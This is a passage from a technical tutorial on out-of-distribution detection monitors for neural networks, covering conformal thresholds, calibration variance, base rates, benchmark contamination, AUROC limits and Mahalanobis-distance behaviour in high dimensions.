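The engineer chooses the threshold at which a vote count or a distance raises an alarm. The fourth premise is that a threshold chosen on normal data keeps the same false-alarm rate in use. Even if it does, a published detection rate can mislead readers about how useful the alarms will be.

### Thresholds from a formula and from data

The engineer can set the threshold using the Gaussian assumption. If a layer's N activations are jointly Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance of normal inputs follows a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom. For 40 neurons, 5% of normal inputs would have a squared distance above 55.8, so the engineer could use that value as the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate without measuring any false alarms.

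The number is wrong if any part of the assumption is wrong. Suppose the engineer uses the diagonal distance, which ignores correlations, and every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.43. About 17% of normal inputs then have a distance above 55.8, even though each neuron is perfectly Gaussian.

It is safer to run a calibration set through the network and set the threshold at a quantile of its scores. Conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns scores into guarantees, makes this exact. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare each new input with n calibration inputs and calculate

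p = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

The monitor flags the input if p is at most α, the target false-alarm rate. With 200 calibration inputs and a target of 10%, it flags the input if at most 19 calibration inputs score as high or higher.

If the new input comes from the same source as the 200 calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in the top 20 is therefore 20/201, or just under 10%. This holds for any network and any score, whether or not the scores are Gaussian.

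The calibration inputs and the new input must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, note that independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. The calibration inputs must also be separate from the training data.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that scored inputs at random would also satisfy it, and would detect 10% of OOD inputs.

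### How much the realised rate varies

The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. Any one set may contain too many odd inputs, which makes the threshold too loose, or too few, which makes it too strict. For continuous scores, the actual false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

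With 200 inputs and a 10% target, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(20, 181) distribution, which has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. Nine out of ten calibration sets give a rate between about 6.7% and 13.6%. With only 100 inputs, the rate exceeds 15% about 6% of the time. Novello and colleagues checked the formula by dividing 530,000 spare SVHN images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 and measuring each set's false-alarm rate on all the other images. The 53 rates closely matched the predicted distribution.

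Low targets need much more calibration data. With n calibration inputs and a target rate of α, the standard deviation of the realised rate is roughly 1/√(nα) as a fraction of the target. According to Bates and colleagues, a monitor with a 1% target can still have a realised rate above 1.5% with 1,600 calibration inputs.

An engineer who wants more certainty that the false-alarm rate will stay within the target can use a stricter threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure for finding a threshold that meets the target with a chosen probability. With 200 inputs, to be 90% certain that the rate stays below 10%, the monitor may flag a new input only if it ranks in the top 15 of 201. The average false-alarm rate is then 7.5%, and the monitor detects fewer OOD inputs.

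### When normal inputs change

More calibration data doesn't keep the false-alarm rate at its chosen level if later inputs come from a different source. The rate can change even when only the proportions of familiar inputs change. Suppose a driving monitor flags 3% of daytime images and 23% of night images, and 90% of the calibration images show daytime. The overall false-alarm rate is 5%. If half the images show night in winter, the rate rises to 13%, even though the calibration set contained both kinds of image.

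*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) acknowledges this limit. Its monitor warns of failures in robots that follow spoken or written instructions. The conformal guarantee covers only successful runs under familiar conditions. For altered conditions, the paper keeps the same threshold and reports measured performance without a guarantee.

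The score itself can also stop separating normal inputs from unusual ones, and changing the threshold can't fix that. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors of unusual events in surveillance video and reported the equal-error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. This averaged 34.9% on footage from the dataset that the detector had been fitted to and 50.2% on footage from other datasets, which is no better than guessing.

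The fourth premise therefore holds in a narrow sense. An engineer can closely control the false-alarm rate while the input distribution stays the same, but an OOD detector is mainly useful where that distribution may change.

### The 2024 re-test of the Gaussian monitor

In their 2021 comparison of the Gaussian monitor with boxes, Hashemi and colleagues chose a new threshold for each experiment. When Hashemi and colleagues tested the monitor again in 2024, they set every threshold on held-out images so that 90% of the normal images that the network classified correctly would pass.

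They also changed what the monitor had to detect, from OOD inputs to the network's mistakes. They therefore left out altered or foreign images that the network still classified correctly, such as a rotated truck labeled as a truck, and added normal images that it misclassified.

One network classified the photographs of CIFAR-10 and the other the German traffic signs of GTSRB. The "original" monitor in the table uses the activations of the second-to-last hidden layer. The other two use the pre-activations of the last hidden layer, and the multivariate one is a Mahalanobis distance with a full covariance matrix. The figures are the percentages of inputs flagged:

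| Inputs that the network got wrong | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, clustered | CIFAR-10, multivariate | Traffic signs, original | Traffic signs, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 10.8 | 21.7 | 24.2 | 41.1 | 49.9 |
| Textures | 4.0 | 15.0 | 12.0 | 73.4 | 76.6 |
| The other network's dataset | 19.0 | 39.0 | 57.0 | 70.3 | 75.0 |
| Similar new classes (CIFAR-100 or Chinese signs) | 8.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 49.1 | 62.8 |
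| Gaussian noise | 7.8 | 19.5 | 18.9 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 5.6 | 26.2 | 15.6 | 80.2 | 80.4 |
| Changed contrast | 20.0 | 32.4 | 42.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| Blur | 5.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 | 28.7 | 38.7 |
| Inverted colours | 8.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 75.0 | 87.1 |
| Rotation | 6.9 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 46.5 | 48.3 |
| Changed brightness | 15.8 | 24.6 | 34.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 |

A monitor that flagged 10% of inputs at random would catch 10% in every row. On CIFAR-10, the original monitor did worse than that in seven of the eleven rows. It flagged only 4% of the textures, but 19% of the traffic signs. If 10% of the correctly classified photographs were really flagged, the monitor flagged textures and blurred photographs less often than ordinary photographs.

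Small samples explain only part of this. The percentages for textures and traffic signs are consistent with samples of about 100 images each. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), a software tool for tuning and comparing monitors, uses the standard 95% interval r ± 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n) for a rate r measured on n inputs. For the textures this gives 4% ± 3.8 points, which is entirely below 10%. For CIFAR-100 it gives 8% ± 5.3 points, which includes 10%, so the difference could be due to chance.

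Tied votes may also have contributed. Vote counts are whole numbers, so a threshold can rarely give a false alarm rate of exactly 10%. With 40 independent Gaussian neurons, flagging images with 35 or fewer votes gives 3.4% false alarms, and raising the cutoff to 36 gives 10.7%. If ties kept the actual false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 near 4%, flagging 4% of textures would be no worse than chance, but the monitor would still be useless for detecting them.

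Detection rates were far higher on the traffic-sign network, ranging from 28.7% for blur to 97.3% for changed contrast. An engineer therefore can't assume that the method will be useful on one network because it worked well on another.

Clustering improved the per-neuron test. For each class, Hashemi and colleagues divided the normal pre-activation vectors into three clusters and gave each cluster its own intervals. On CIFAR-10, this raised detection rates by 11 to 25 points over the same layer without clusters, and by 9 to 21 points over the original monitor. On traffic signs, the gain over the original monitor ranged from 0 to 15 points.

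But clustering hurt the multivariate test. With three clusters, it flagged 43% of traffic signs instead of 57%, and its other detection rates fell too. Perhaps clusters let the per-neuron test roughly account for correlations that the multivariate test's covariance matrix already contains. That would explain why clustering didn't help the multivariate test, but not why it lowered the detection rates. Without clusters, the multivariate test beat the clustered per-neuron test in six of the eleven rows.

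Pre-activations worked much better than activations. Using the last hidden layer's pre-activations, the clustered monitor flagged 39% of traffic signs and 21.7% of misclassified photographs. With activations from the same layer, it flagged 3% and 1.6%. After the ReLU, the monitor can no longer tell a slightly negative value from a very negative one. (The resulting zeros also produce more tied votes, which might have lowered the false-alarm rate as well.)

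The benefit of clustering may depend on this choice. Without clustering, the monitor flagged 19% of traffic signs using the second-to-last layer's activations. With two clusters, it flagged 7%.

Hashemi and colleagues also tried monitoring only the quarter of the neurons that most influence the class scores. The clustered monitor still flagged 36% of traffic signs and 19.6% of misclassified photographs, but its rate for CIFAR-100 fell from 20% to 12%. Detection dropped only slightly in most rows, as one would expect if the neurons' votes are correlated.

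### Why most alarms may be false

A monitor with a good detection rate can still raise mostly false alarms if OOD inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and a monitor detects 80% of OOD inputs with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of a million inputs, it flags 800 of the 1,000 OOD ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 normal ones, so about 1 alarm in 60 is correct.

In general, if a share π of inputs is OOD, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are correct is

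πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

In the example, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250, for half the alarms to be correct. Setting a conformal threshold with that rate needs at least 1,249 calibration inputs. Keeping the standard deviation of the realised rate to a tenth of the target rate would take about 125,000.

Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for systems that detect intruders in computer networks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that these systems still have it. Most machine-learning detectors had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and the rare exceptions had rates as low as 1 in 1,000.

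The base rate can also reverse the choice between two detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. If 1% of images are AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alarms are correct but only 13% of the ensemble's are, because the ensemble raises 9.4 times as many false alarms on real images.

As Hashemi and colleagues worded it in 2021, the false-alarm rate is the share of flagged inputs that are actually in-distribution, which would be 98.4% in the 1-in-1,000 example. They also called it the Type-1 error, but that term normally means the share of in-distribution inputs that are flagged, which is 5% here.

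The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. An engineer can control it if the monitor checks inputs in batches. For a target rate α, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/m, and flags the i inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this controls the false discovery rate with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets. The procedure still needs a lot of calibration data when OOD inputs are rare. To flag a single input out of 1,000 at a target of 10%, it needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less, which requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs.

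### Test sets that contain normal images

The detection rates themselves depend on the test images being what their labels suggest. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked the datasets that researchers commonly use as OOD images for ImageNet networks. They looked at 400 random images from each, ignored the unclear ones, and counted the images that showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

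| OOD test set | Images that show an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the out-of-distribution classes overlap with ImageNet's own. For example, Places has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet has one for hay. Other images contain an object from an ImageNet class even though their label names something else, such as a plane in a photograph labelled "sky" or a zebra in one labelled "striped".

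A good detector should accept many of these images, but the benchmark counts each acceptance as a miss. With a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, a perfect detector would have a miss rate of about 57% on Places. A stronger network can score worse than a weaker one because it is more likely to recognise a familiar object in the background.

When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their sample of Species, the miss rate on a vision transformer fell by 33.2 percentage points for the Mahalanobis distance and by 25.6 points for softmax confidence. Contamination had therefore inflated both miss rates and hidden part of the Mahalanobis distance's advantage over softmax confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 new classes, and checked every image by hand.

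A benchmark can also include a trained class in its OOD set by mistake. *Decodable but Not Detectable* traced poor results on near OOD inputs to such a mistake. The detector had been fitted on examples of a class that the benchmark treated as OOD, and no detector should be expected to find such inputs unusual.

### Tuning on the kind of input being tested

Tuning usually makes a detector look too good. The Mahalanobis detector of 2018 lost about 20 points when it was tuned without images from the OOD test dataset, and the Gaussian monitor is just as easy to tune for a particular target.

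Azeem and colleagues tuned several monitors for an MNIST network to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of normal digits. The tuned Gaussian monitor detected 99% of the photographs and 91% of Japanese characters. However, it flagged 29% of both normal digits and digits with Gaussian noise, so it detected the noise no better than chance. It flagged only 20% of blurred digits. The box monitor flagged 9% of normal digits and none of the photographs. Azeem and colleagues searched for good settings at random, so a better search might have improved the box monitor's results.

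The tuning photographs came from the same dataset as the test photographs, though they were different photographs. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much this helps. The method fits a score once with half of the OOD dataset under test and once with other OOD datasets, then tests both versions on the remaining half. The difference in AUROC is the "inflation", the part of the result that comes from fitting the score on that particular dataset. The second version's AUROC is closer to what an engineer can expect on unforeseen inputs.

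Tuning on artificial OOD inputs avoids the problem, but *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) found that when those inputs are noise, the results depend strongly on the amount of noise.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC summarises performance at every possible threshold, including those with too many false alarms to be usable. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested the confidence-based method of Liang and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 network. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the method missed 50.9% of SVHN images despite an AUROC of 0.899, and 4.3% of small ImageNet photographs, where its AUROC was 0.991.

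Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object to choosing a separate threshold for each OOD dataset. At the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common, both rates are 4.7% for the ImageNet photographs and 18.5% for SVHN. But the threshold is different for each dataset, and a monitor in use can have only one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from normal data, or from a separate OOD dataset, and keeping it for all the tests.

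In the surveillance study, detectors set to catch 90% of unusual frames typically raised about 31,900 false alarms an hour, out of 36,000 frames at 10 frames a second.

AUROC also does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are. Ferreira and colleagues prefer the area under the precision–recall curve when one group is much larger than the other, because precision is the share of alarms that are correct. But that area depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set, so a benchmark with equal numbers of normal and OOD images still overstates performance for a system where 1 input in 1,000 is OOD.

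The ranking of two detectors can also change with the mix. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) points out that AUROC compares inputs across groups, such as a blurred image with a noisy one. A detector can therefore have the higher AUROC within every group but the lower AUROC overall.

Small differences in AUROC deserve little weight. Novello and colleagues corrected the AUROC of many methods on OpenOOD for the limited number of normal test images, using a bound that holds with 99% certainty. The correction lowered most figures by 1 to 2 points, while the best methods often differ by less than one point. The corrected figures are cautious bounds rather than better estimates, so they don't show which method is ahead.

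Rounding differences can make an AUROC unreliable. When Azeem and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance to separate digits from CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC was 1.00 on a GPU and 0.47 on a CPU. The numbers from the two processors differed by at most about a millionth, but a standard routine for estimating the covariance matrix produced very different results from them. A detector this sensitive to rounding needs a more stable covariance matrix before its AUROC can be trusted.

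## Why distance from the mean misleads in high dimensions

The third premise is that an input is more unusual the farther its activations are from the mean. Poor covariance estimates and oddly shaped distributions can make this ranking wrong, but it can be wrong even without them. To see why, suppose the activations are Gaussian and the engineer knows every mean and variance exactly.

### Normal inputs lie in a thin shell

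Take a layer of 1,024 independent neurons and replace each activation with its z-score. The squared distance from the mean is then

D² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₁₀₂₄².

The average of z² is the variance of z, which is 1. For a Gaussian, the average of z⁴ is 3, so the variance of z² is 3 − 1 = 2. Means and variances of independent terms add, so D², the sum of 1,024 such terms, has a mean of 1,024, a variance of 2,048 and a standard deviation of about 45. For correlated neurons, the full Mahalanobis distance has the same form, with principal components in place of neurons.

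The distance itself is therefore about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so normal inputs form a thin shell around the mean. About 99.5% of them are between 30 and 34 from the mean, and the chance that one comes within 16 is less than 1 in 10¹⁴¹.

The density of a standard Gaussian in 1024 dimensions is highest at the mean, where it is about 10²²² times the density at a distance of 32. But most inputs lie at a distance of about 32, because there is far more space there than near the mean. The volume of a thin layer at distance r grows in proportion to r¹⁰²³, so the share of inputs at that distance is proportional to r¹⁰²³ × exp(−r²/2), which peaks at √1023, or about 32. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian distribution over images whose mean is a uniform grey.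 The grey image has the highest density, but random samples never look like it.

The shell is less distinct in small layers. The standard deviation of D² is √(2/N) times its mean, or 22% of the mean for 40 neurons, 4.4% for 1,024 and 2.2% for 4,096.

### Three unusual inputs and three tests

An input to the 1,024-neuron layer could be unusual in at least three ways. It could shift a single neuron's activation by 5 standard deviations on top of its usual variation, shift every activation by 0.3 standard deviations, or put every activation exactly at its mean.

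The table shows how often three tests flag these inputs. The vote count uses intervals of two standard deviations, as in the Gaussian monitor. The largest deviation is the largest absolute z-score in the layer. The vote count can only take whole values, so its false-alarm rate is 5.5%, compared with 5% for the other two tests.

| Input | Vote count | Largest deviation | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
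| One neuron moves by 5 | 7% | 84% | 14% |
| Every neuron moves by 0.3 | 44% | 9% | 63% |
| Every neuron is at its mean | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The single large change adds 25 to the squared distance on average, but ordinary variation in the other neurons makes the score vary by 45. With a threshold of about 1,100, most of these inputs pass. The vote count does even worse because the input loses only one vote. The largest deviation works well here because its threshold is 4.06, and an activation shifted by 5 standard deviations usually exceeds that.

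The small change in every neuron adds 0.09 × 1,024, or about 92, to the squared distance. This increase is 2 standard deviations of the score, but the change is barely visible in any one neuron. On average, 57 activations are outside their intervals instead of the usual 47, and the largest deviation hardly grows.

An input exactly at the mean has a squared distance of 0, a largest deviation of 0 and all 1,024 votes. It gets the safest possible score on every test, although no normal input looks like it. Only about 2 in 10²¹ normal inputs get all 1,024 votes.

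An engineer can combine the largest deviation and the squared distance, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. The combination detects at least 78% of the single large changes and about half of the small overall shifts, but it still accepts the input at the mean.

### How irrelevant neurons dilute a signal

Both changes would be much easier to detect with a test designed for them. The single change is 5 standard deviations in its own neuron. For the overall shift, an engineer who knew which way each neuron moves could flip the signs of the z-scores for neurons that move down, then add up all the z-scores. The shift would be 0.3 × √1,024 = 9.6 standard deviations of that sum. The squared distance does worse because it includes every direction, and each one adds noise.

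More neurons make a concentrated change harder to detect and a widespread one easier. The table gives the average rise in the squared distance, in standard deviations of the normal score:

| Neurons | One neuron moves by 5 | Every neuron moves by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| 4,096 | 0.28 | 4.1 |

With 1,024 neurons, one neuron would have to move by nearly 9 standard deviations for the squared distance to flag the input half the time. Better estimates of the mean and covariance wouldn't help. *Detection of cybersecurity attacks through analysis of web browsing activities* (2021) reports simulations in which the Mahalanobis distance used the true mean and covariance, but the irrelevant variables included in the sum still masked the anomalies.

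Slightly smaller deviations in many neurons can also offset a very large deviation in one. If 1,023 activations are 10% closer to their means than usual, the squared distance falls by about 194. The remaining neuron could then be 14 standard deviations from its mean, and the input would still have an average score.

### Flagging inputs that are too close to the mean

A two-sided test, which flags squared distances that are unusually small or unusually large, always catches the input at the mean. With 1,024 neurons and 2.5% false alarms on each side, the test accepts squared distances between about 937 and 1,115. However, the upper threshold has to rise from 1,100 to 1,115, which lowers the detection rate for the overall shift from 63% to 51% and for the single large change from 14% to 9%.

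Nalisnick and colleagues devised such a test for generative models, which learn the distribution of their training images and can calculate the likelihood of a new one. They wanted to explain why a model called Glow, trained on the photographs of CIFAR-10, gave the house numbers in SVHN a higher likelihood than its own training images, yet never generated a house number. They suggested that house numbers, like the grey image, had a high density but lay outside the region that samples come from.

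Information theorists call that region the typical set. It consists of the inputs for which −log p(x) is close to its average, the entropy of the distribution. For the standardised Gaussian, −log p(x) is D²/2 plus a constant, so an input is typical if D² is close to N.

The test of Nalisnick and colleagues works on batches of images:

1. Calculate the average of −log p(x) over the training images.
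2. Draw many random batches from held-out normal images, calculate the same average for each batch, and record how far it is from the training average.
3. Set the threshold so that about 1% of these batches exceed it.
4. Flag a new batch if its average is farther from the training average than the threshold, in either direction.

Averaging the score over a batch reduces its noise. The average over ten inputs has a standard deviation 3.2 times smaller than the score of a single input, so a shift of 2 standard deviations becomes 6.4. The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged with Glow. False-alarm rates were between 0% and 2%.

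| Training images | OOD images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Clothing (F-MNIST) | Digits (MNIST) | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Needing a batch of ten is a serious restriction for a monitor that has to judge each input as it arrives. Testing in batches also assumes that all ten inputs come from the same source, but in practice OOD inputs may arrive one at a time among normal ones.

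Some cases were hard even with large batches. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150. When Glow was trained on photographs of faces, CIFAR images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than new faces did, so no threshold on the distance from that average could have flagged the CIFAR images and accepted the faces.

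Nalisnick and colleagues also tried a version closer to a test of activations. Glow converts each image into a vector that should follow a standard Gaussian, so they measured the vector's distance from a sphere of radius √N. The results were erratic. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, this version flagged 87% of two-image batches from ImageNet, compared with 64% for the likelihood version. But it flagged only 35% of batches of 25 house-number images, while the likelihood version flagged 100%. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the vectors may not be Gaussian.

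### When is a two-sided test worth its cost?

Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian concentrate in a shell away from the mean, but researchers dispute whether this explains the failures of real generative models. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attributed the failures to errors in the models' estimates of the data distribution. They also proved that, without an assumption about which OOD inputs matter, no method can guarantee better results than guessing.

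The Gaussian example shows why such an assumption is needed. If OOD inputs were spread evenly over a large region of the 1,024-dimensional space, hardly any would be near the mean, and flagging only large distances would be the best possible test. A two-sided test makes sense if some source produces inputs whose activations vary less than normal. If those activations had half the normal standard deviation, for example, the squared distances would be around 256. A two-sided test would flag practically all of these inputs, which a one-sided test would accept.

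Such inputs seem to occur. Müller and Hein (2025) report in *Mahalanobis++* that the Mahalanobis distance often accepts images of a single colour, which tend to produce small activations. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested the distance on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Its AUROC was below 0.5, worse than guessing, on recordings altered with a high-pass filter, which removes slow waves. The altered recordings therefore tended to be closer to a class mean than normal ones. A two-sided test might have flagged them, but we can't tell from the AUROC alone whether they were close enough to the mean to stand out.

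*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) found that, on tabular data, the two-sided test did worse than a one-sided likelihood test on every overall measure. The two-sided test helped on only one dataset, a set of yeast measurements where the one-sided test had an AUROC below 0.5.

A two-sided test also doesn't prevent dilution or cancellation, because it still reduces the whole layer to one sum. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) similarly notes that the batch test can be expected to detect only changes that shift the average likelihood.

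Newer methods apply the idea to single inputs. *SCOPED* (2025) does this with diffusion models, a type of generative model, and sets its threshold on in-distribution data. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the features of pretrained networks and compares the steepness of the log-density at an input with its curvature there. For the standardised Gaussian, the resulting statistic is D²/N, which is close to 1 for in-distribution inputs. For other distributions the typical value may differ from 1, but the paper reports that it is consistent across in-distribution inputs, so an engineer could measure it on a calibration set.

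### Keeping only some of the components

An engineer could reduce dilution by leaving out directions that add noise but no signal. If the test uses only 100 of the 1,024 neurons, the squared distance of normal inputs has a standard deviation of 14 instead of 45. The detection rate then rises from 14% to about 50% if the 100 include the neuron that moves by 5 standard deviations, but falls to the false-alarm rate of 5% if they don't. Choosing the 100 at random gives a detection rate of 9% on average, which is worse than keeping all 1,024, so selection helps only if the engineer has some idea of where the signal will be.

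Kamoi and Kobayashi's partial Mahalanobis distance uses only some of the principal components. In their comparison of CIFAR-10 with SVHN, using the low-variance components worked as well as using all of them, while using the nine with the most variance gave an AUROC of only 0.881.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The two datasets differed mainly in the 120 directions with the most variance. Their average distances were similar in the remaining directions, which contributed so much to the total distance that the AUROC was only 0.750. Keeping only the top 76 directions raised the AUROC to 0.797, while removing the top directions lowered it.

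The disagreement probably arises because, relative to CIFAR-100, SVHN is far OOD and CIFAR-10 is near OOD. SVHN's house numbers may change features that hardly vary among photographs of objects. The new kinds of object in CIFAR-10 may produce unusual combinations of the features that distinguish the known kinds.

The choice of components therefore depends on which inputs the engineer expects. *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) keeps only the components with the least variance, which is reasonable because it aims to detect subtle defects. But Ren and colleagues found the best number of components by trying every possible number on the OOD images themselves, which isn't an option for unforeseen inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a selection that suits one OOD dataset can make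 detection worse on others.

### The relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues proposed a way to reduce dilution without choosing a number of components. They fit a second Gaussian to all the normal data, ignoring the classes, and subtract the distance to its mean:

relative score = smallest value over the classes c of [D_c²(x) − D₀²(x)].

Here D_c² is the usual squared distance to the mean of class c, using the covariance matrix shared by all classes. D₀² is the squared distance to the overall mean, using the covariance matrix of all the normal data. A direction in which the classes don't differ has the same mean and variance in both Gaussians, so it adds the same amount to both distances, and these contributions cancel out.

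A simulation demonstrated that distance from the mean can mislead in high dimensions. Two classes had 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, and differed only in the first feature, where their means were −1 and 1. The OOD inputs had means of −3 and 3 in that feature, 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean. Their other features followed the same distribution as those of the two classes.

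The plain distance had an AUROC of 0.831, although the first feature alone separated the groups clearly. This matches the earlier calculation. The change adds 64 to the squared distance, and the difference between the scores of a random OOD input and a random normal one has a standard deviation of about 66, so the OOD input scores higher about 83% of the time.

The relative distance separated the groups perfectly. In the first feature, the overall variance is 0.0625 within the classes plus 1 between them, or 1.0625. An OOD input at 3 has a squared distance of 2²/0.0625 = 64 from the nearest class mean and 3²/1.0625 = 8.5 from the overall mean. Subtracting the second from the first gives a relative score of about 56, while normal inputs score around zero. The subtraction also removes almost all of what the other 1,023 features contribute, including their noise.

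The relative distance also loses any signal in those features. If an OOD input were 8 standard deviations from the mean in the second feature instead of the first, both distances would rise by 64 and the relative score would not change. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in all the shared features would cancel in the same way. An input exactly at a class mean would still get nearly the lowest possible score. The simulation put the signal in the one feature that the relative distance keeps, so it shows the most favourable case for the method.

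Real networks are less clear-cut. Here are some of the AUROC figures that Ren and colleagues report on near OOD data. The requests are things people ask a voice assistant to do, and the DNA sequences come from different kinds of bacteria:

| Normal and OOD data | Network | Plain | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | convolutional, trained on CIFAR-100 only | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | vision transformer, pretrained | 0.672 | 0.799 |
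| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | the same, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| Known and new requests | BERT, pretrained | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| Known and new requests | the same, fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Known and new bacteria | BERT, pretrained on DNA | 0.485 | 0.604 |
| Known and new bacteria | the same, fine-tuned | 0.559 | 0.720 |

The relative distance helped considerably when the network had not been fine-tuned on the normal classes. A pretrained network computes many features that have nothing to do with those classes, and the subtraction removes much of their noise. Fine-tuning alone seems to remove many of these features. After fine-tuning, the plain distance was slightly better for the vision transformer and for the requests, but the relative distance was still much better on DNA.

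The relative distance was also more stable on the DNA sequences. As Ren and colleagues trained a convolutional network, the AUROC of the plain distance rose to 0.662 and then fell to 0.531, so further training made the detector worse even though it made the network better at classifying new sequences. The AUROC of the relative distance rose with the accuracy and then levelled off.

In later tests on ImageNet, the benefit again depended on fine-tuning. Janiak and colleagues found the largest gains on networks that were pretrained but not fine-tuned on ImageNet. On the 12 transformers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, both distances had the same average miss rate. The relative distance was better on seven and worse on five, by no more than 2.7 percentage points either way. The relative distance is therefore worth trying on a general-purpose network used without fine-tuning, but there is little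 reason to expect an improvement on a fine-tuned classifier.

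## When activations are not Gaussian

A mean and a standard deviation fully describe a neuron's activations on normal inputs if those activations are Gaussian. A ReLU neuron's activations are never exactly Gaussian, because they cannot be negative and are often exactly zero. How much this harms detection depends on the shape of the distribution. Three invented neurons show what can go wrong.

### Three neurons that a mean and a spread describe badly

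Suppose a neuron outputs 0 for 90% of normal images and 5 for the rest. Its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.1 × 25 − 0.5² = 2.25, so its standard deviation is 1.5. The interval within two standard deviations of the mean runs from −2.5 to 3.5. A range test with this interval flags the neuron on the 10% of normal images where it outputs 5, and never flags an output of 0. It also accepts an output of 2.5, which no normal image produces.

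If a neuron fires at a constant strength on a share p of normal images, its activation when it fires is √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above its mean. This exceeds 2 when p is below 20%. Increasing p from 19% to 21% therefore changes the neuron from being out of range every time it fires to never being out of range.

Another neuron's activations might follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and larger ones are increasingly rare. If the mean is 1, the standard deviation is also 1, and the interval runs from −1 to 3. Activations can't fall below zero, so none can cross the lower bound. About 5.0% of normal values exceed 3, close to the 4.6% of a Gaussian's values that fall outside the interval on both sides combined. But a z-score of 5 or more occurs on about 1 normal image in 400, compared with fewer than one in a million for a Gaussian.

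In the last example, the neuron's activation is close to 0 for half of the normal images and close to 4 for the rest. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.3, the neuron's overall standard deviation is about 2.02, and its interval runs from −2.0 to 6.0. An activation of 2 has a z-score of zero and so counts as the most normal, although it lies nearly seven standard deviations from the centre of either cluster. An activation of 5.5 is also in range. Almost no normal image is out of range, so the neuron's vote is of little use.

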